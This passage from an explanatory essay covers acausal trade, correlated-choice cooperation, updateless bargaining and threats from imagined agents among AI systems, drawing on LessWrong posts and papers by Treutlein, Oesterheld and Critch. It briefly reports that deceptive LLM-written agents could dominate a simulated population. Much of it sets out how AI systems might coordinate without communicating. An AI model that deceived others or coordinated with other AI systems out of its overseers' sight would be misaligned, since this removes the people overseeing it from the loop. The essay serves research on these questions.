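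The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to agents that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated evolution, in which higher-scoring types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could come to dominate the population. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score came to dominate.

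These results show that models can write programs that respond to other programs, but they aren't a direct test of FairBot or its rivals. Each program played ten rounds, so it could cooperate by rewarding and punishing earlier moves without reading any code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. The agents still adapted to their opponents, mostly by writing new programs between stages. After the first stage, a model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of their strategic choices as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

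The Center on Long-Term Risk reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. It plans to test whether they endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

None of these studies tests awareness growth. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents may meet programs they did not foresee, but they can rewrite their own programs after every stage, so they never have to choose between an old commitment and a new hypothesis. Researchers could test this directly by having a model commit to a policy and then face a type of opponent that its instructions had left out. They could compare its response with the one it gives when it is told about that type before the game. If the two differ, the model may be using the opponent's move as evidence as well as a source of new ideas.

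## Trade between AI systems that cannot communicate

Two AI systems on planets too far apart to communicate might still be able to exchange favours, even though they can't read each other as Alice's and Bob's programs can. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes how two agents could each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. People call this acausal trade because neither agent's action causes the other's.

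### A trade without contact

Suppose one system wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere, and another wants as many staples as possible. The paperclip system's planet has materials that suit staples, so it can make either 10 paperclips or 30 staples. The staple system can make either 10 staples or 30 paperclips.

| What the systems do | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes what it wants | 10 | 10 |
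| Each makes what the other wants | 30 | 30 |
| Only the paperclip system makes what the other wants | 0 | 40 |
| Only the staple system makes what the other wants | 40 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the systems could get out of it as follows:

1. The paperclip system has no direct evidence of the staple system, but it reasons that a system with those goals and materials probably exists.
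2. It works out that each of them could make three of the other's product for every one of its own that it gives up.
3. It concludes that the staple system will make paperclips if it predicts staples in return, and otherwise won't.
4. The staple system reasons in the same way about the paperclip system.
5. Each makes what the other wants. They ship nothing, and neither ever finds out whether the other did its part.

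One objection is that the paperclip system could back out at the last moment. *Acausal Trade* replies that a good enough predictor would foresee this and make staples instead. The trade therefore depends on the third step, because if the staple system were going to make paperclips anyway, the paperclip system should also make paperclips and get all 40.

Let d be the amount by which making staples raises the probability that the other system makes paperclips. The paperclip system gives up 10 paperclips and gains an average of 30d, so it should trade only if d is above 1/3. The value of d must account for the chance that the other system doesn't exist. Suppose that, if the other system exists, making staples raises its probability of making paperclips by 50 percentage points. If it exists with probability 80%, d is 0.4 and the trade gains 2 paperclips on average. If it exists with probability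 60%, d is 0.3 and the trade loses 1 on average.

### Cooperation by correlated choice

Two systems that reason alike may not need to predict each other in detail, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, as exact copies can in a prisoner's dilemma. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this to a very large universe, which probably contains agents that reason much as we do but have other values. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account.

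An agent that trades by prediction helps a partner because the partner would otherwise withhold its help. With correlated choice, the agent may help a partner that can do nothing for it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives the example of three agents in a circle, each benefiting the next.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* acknowledges that the link between two agents' choices weakens as the agents become less alike. Oesterheld argues that weak links can still add up. Suppose a choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of determining what each of a million other agents does. If these chances are independent, the choice almost certainly determines what roughly a thousand of them do. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the choices are linked and otherwise none are, the choice most likely influences nobody.

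Treutlein models this kind of cooperation as a bargain among n agents of different types, where an agent's type covers its values and its circumstances. If what agents do for each other simply adds up, an agent of type t can expect

what it does for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′. Here p(t′ | t) is the probability, in the view of an agent of type t, that any other agent is of type t′, and u(t′, t) is how much each agent of type t′ does for agents of type t. In a large universe the first term hardly matters.

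In the example, this changes the condition for cooperating. Let q be the share of other agents that the paperclip system expects to be staple systems, and suppose the rest are also paperclip systems. If everyone cooperates, the system gains 30q from the staple systems but loses 10(1 − q), because the other paperclip systems also stop making paperclips. It gains overall only if q is above 1/4.

The gains from trade can shrink quickly as agents come to expect that most others share their values. Treutlein works out two cases in which two types of agents divide their resources by the Nash bargaining solution. Each type values resources by the square root of their amount in the first case and by the logarithm in the second, where extra resources soon add very little. The percentages below follow from Treutlein's formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

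| Chance that another agent has different values | Gain from cooperating (square root) | Gain from cooperating (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, halving the chance cuts the gain by far more than half, because there are fewer partners and each one gives less.

An AI system's choices are most strongly linked to those of its exact copies, but the copies share its goals, so it has nothing to trade with them. The best trading partners would reason alike but have different goals. Systems that different owners trained by similar methods might fit that description, though nobody knows how strongly their choices would be linked.

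Treutlein sees no principled distinction between correlated choice and trade by prediction. To estimate what a similar agent will do, an agent must work out how a slightly different mind would respond to a slightly different problem, while that mind is trying to do the same. Treutlein also thinks that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, whereas humans might manage correlated choice.

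### Keeping the bargain after learning who won

In the examples so far, both systems exist, so even an updateful system may trade if it takes the link between their choices into account. But it can lose the trade by learning too much. If an updateful paperclip system simulates its partner and sees it making paperclips, the paperclip system has no further reason to make staples. The partner can foresee this, so it makes staples for itself.

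Updatelessness matters even more when the partner could have returned the favor only in a world that didn't come about. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a system that values paperclips or one that values staples controls the only planet. The winner can make 10 of its own product or 30 of the other's. Before the toss, the paperclip system expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 paperclips if each winner serves itself, and 0.5 × 30 = 15 if each winner serves the loser. The same is true of the staple system and its staples, so both would agree to serve the loser. If the paperclip system then wins, the staple system has nothing to offer it. An updateful winner therefore makes 10 paperclips, while an updateless winner keeps the agreement it would have made before the toss, as in counterfactual mugging, and makes 30 staples and no paperclips.

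Wei Dai posed a harder version in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, where the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin. The winner can make 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and the staple system asks for control of the universe, arguing that the winner would have agreed to this before it knew the digit. Dai asks whether the winner should also honour a deal it would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

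One commenter on Dai's post argued that the winner should keep everything because the loser has no leverage. The same commenter then noticed that learning the digit seems to make the situation worse whatever the digit is, since the larger prize disappears either way, and was left unsure which decision was right. Another commenter gave a different reason for the winner to hand over control, which was that similar games are probably being played elsewhere with the roles reversed, and staple systems that won those games would make paperclips. That would make the problem one of correlated choice again, but only if those games exist.

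The same choice arises without exotic decision theory. In Dai's practical example, two people who are building an AI together must decide whether to fix the weight of each person's goals now or let the AI settle the weights later, when it knows more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that rival powers might make before an intelligence explosion. Early deals can't draw on what the parties learn later, but some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a power that has pulled ahead has no reason to negotiate. People would have to sign such a deal before then. An updateless system can act as if it had signed, but it has to work out the terms and the parties it would have agreed with.

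### When the system thinks of a new partner

Treutlein assumes that agents commit to a compromise once and don't change it when they learn more about their situation. The assumption is reasonable if they never learn anything that matters, but conceiving of a new kind of partner might matter.

Suppose the paperclip system's existing deals give it 20 more paperclips on average than an updateful system that makes no deals. It then thinks of a system that wants pins. Serving the pin system would mean making 2 fewer paperclips. If the pin system exists and its choice depends on whether the paperclip system serves it, it will make 20 paperclips in return. Let p be the probability that the paperclip system now thinks it should have assigned at the start to both of these conditions being true.

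| Rule | When it serves the pin system |
|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Never |
| Open-minded | If p is above 10% |
| Weighted bargain between hypotheses, with the existing deals | If p is above about 14% |
| Weighted bargain between hypotheses, without any existing deals | Never |

The open-minded system compares an average gain of 20p with a cost of 2. Demski's bargain uses the gain over the updateful policy under each hypothesis. Serving the pin system lowers that gain from 20 to 18 if there is no such partner and raises it from 20 to 38 if there is. The bargain raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability and multiplies the results. Serving the pin system increases this product only if p is above about 14%.

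If the partner didn't exist, trading would leave a system with no existing deals 2 paperclips below its guaranteed minimum, so the bargain forbids the trade, however high p is. This is a serious drawback, because any first trade with an unseen partner may benefit nobody. The system could avoid this problem by treating the partner's existence as ordinary chance within one hypothesis, but then it would be averaging again.

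A new partner may also want a share of what the old partners get. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents can each get 3 alone. The first two can help each other and get 5 each, while the third can do very little for them. If all three bargain, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, even though the third does nothing for the others in that outcome. The first two would each get more by leaving it out, and Treutlein calls such a bargain unstable. If the first two had settled on 5 each before either thought of the third, closed-minded agents would keep those terms. Open-minded agents would also keep them here, because the third can contribute too little, but they would change them for a newcomer that could contribute more.

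That willingness to change has a drawback. As Macé and colleagues replied to Dagon, an open-minded agent gives up no expected value by the revised prior when it drops an old commitment. But its old partner may have foreseen that the agent would some day think of pin systems and cut the partner's share. If so, the partner would have expected less from the trade and offered less from the start.

Vladimir Nesov argues that updateless choice is the best way to use coordination that already exists, for instance between the versions of one agent in different possible situations, but that it doesn't establish coordination between agents that had not thought about each other. This limits what any of these rules can do. When the paperclip system revises its prior, it acts as if it had considered the pin system from the beginning, but the pin system may never have thought of the paperclip system. So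 p has to include the chance that the pin system has made the same discovery about the paperclip system and revised its own plans.

Nesov suggests that agents could coordinate through a contract, which is a computation that several agents allow to influence their actions. For example, two systems might both decide to follow the output of the same simple bargaining program. This decision is in some sense updateful, because each agent starts to take into account a program it had ignored before. The program can then choose updatelessly for both systems, and their choices are linked because the same computation produces them. The systems still have to pick the same program without communicating.

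### Threats from agents that one only imagines

An agent that can discover new trading partners by thinking can also discover agents that would threaten it. Suppose the paperclip system imagines an agent that will destroy 100 paperclips unless the system performs a service that leaves it with 2 fewer paperclips. If the system considers only this threat, giving in seems worthwhile when the threat's probability is above 2%.

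As in Chicken, though, a policy of refusing deters any threatener that can foresee it, so the system should count only threateners that would go ahead whatever its policy. It should also count agents with the opposite demand, like the anti-lizards. If the threatener has a 3% probability, and an equally destructive agent that punishes anyone who gives in has a 2% probability, giving in saves 1 paperclip on average but loses 2.

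In 2026, a LessWrong commenter suspected that for any acausal partner someone wants to tell you about, there are any number of rival partners they would rather you didn't think of. The commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, which ignores all the other gods who might reward different behaviour. An open-minded agent is most at risk after it has imagined the threatener and before it has imagined the rival. This can happen without manipulation, because the agent may think of the threatener first on its own. Closed-mindedness prevents the mistake, but it also rules out the trade with the pin system. Under Demski's bargain, a system with no other gains to offset the loss refuses the threatener's demand, and it refuses the trade for the same reason.

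Threats could also affect a bargain even if nobody makes them. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests. If each chooses the fallback that most improves its bargaining position, Nash's solution gives one player 2.5 and the other 4.75, so the first does worse than it would without a deal. Treutlein thinks coercion should matter less where nobody makes threats, but regards the right choice of fallback as an open problem.

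### Why sceptics doubt that such trades would happen

Another LessWrong commenter argued in 2026 that stories about two agents modelling each other are misleading, because real agents would know nothing about their partners except what they could deduce from their picture of the universe. There are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe. Perhaps fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them would care about any particular favour, and about half of those might respond in a way the agent would hate. *Acausal Trade* suggests that an agent could weight its favours by the probability that each partner exists. That doesn't help if working out the probabilities takes more resources than the trades are worth.

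The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a better answer, called acausal normalcy. Critch proposes that an agent ask which norms a great many agents could accept after reflecting on them, instead of looking for individual partners. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as not entering another civilisation's territory without its consent. Agents could arrive at such norms by argument and proof, much as two FairBots arrive at cooperation, without simulating each other. A general norm would also cover partners that the agent hasn't thought of yet, so it would need less revision as the agent's awareness grows. But Critch doesn't argue at length that agents would favour boundaries over other norms, and doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically. One reader objected that more powerful agents have less to gain from following them.

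Sceptics also point out that agents who can't talk have no way to agree on how to split the gains. Treutlein considers an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Spending x units on Bob's goals is worth √(2x) to him, counted separately for each spender, so the same total is worth more to him when both contribute than when he spends it all himself. If each spends the same amount on Bob's goals, both are better off than without a trade when that amount is between 1.25 and 2.5 units. Alice would like it to be 1.25 and Bob would like it to be 2.5.

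| What they do | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both follow Alice's favourite terms | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Both follow Bob's favourite terms | 10 | 4.47 |
| Each follows their own favourite terms | 11.25 | 3.82 |

The last row suggests that Alice and Bob can both gain from the trade, with little waste, even if they disagree about the split. This holds only if each is willing to help without insisting that the other accept their favourite terms. If both insist, neither helps, and the outcome is the one in the first row.

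The doubt about whether the choices are linked at all is harder to answer. *Acausal Trade* mentions several possible links, including knowledge of each other's source code, similar designs and simulation, but a small system can't simulate a much larger one in detail. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen among all the programs one could write in some simple language, instead of only programs chosen because they trade. Programs that make concessions to nonexistent partners because of a modelling error might vastly outnumber those that really trade.

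Another commenter suggested getting around the difference in size by observing large systems while they are still small. An observer may be able to see a young system commit to a policy that it will still follow when it is too large to simulate, which would give the observer real evidence of a link. But as the commenter admitted, the system would have to commit early, when it is most likely to choose badly. It would also have thought of the fewest potential trading partners at that point.
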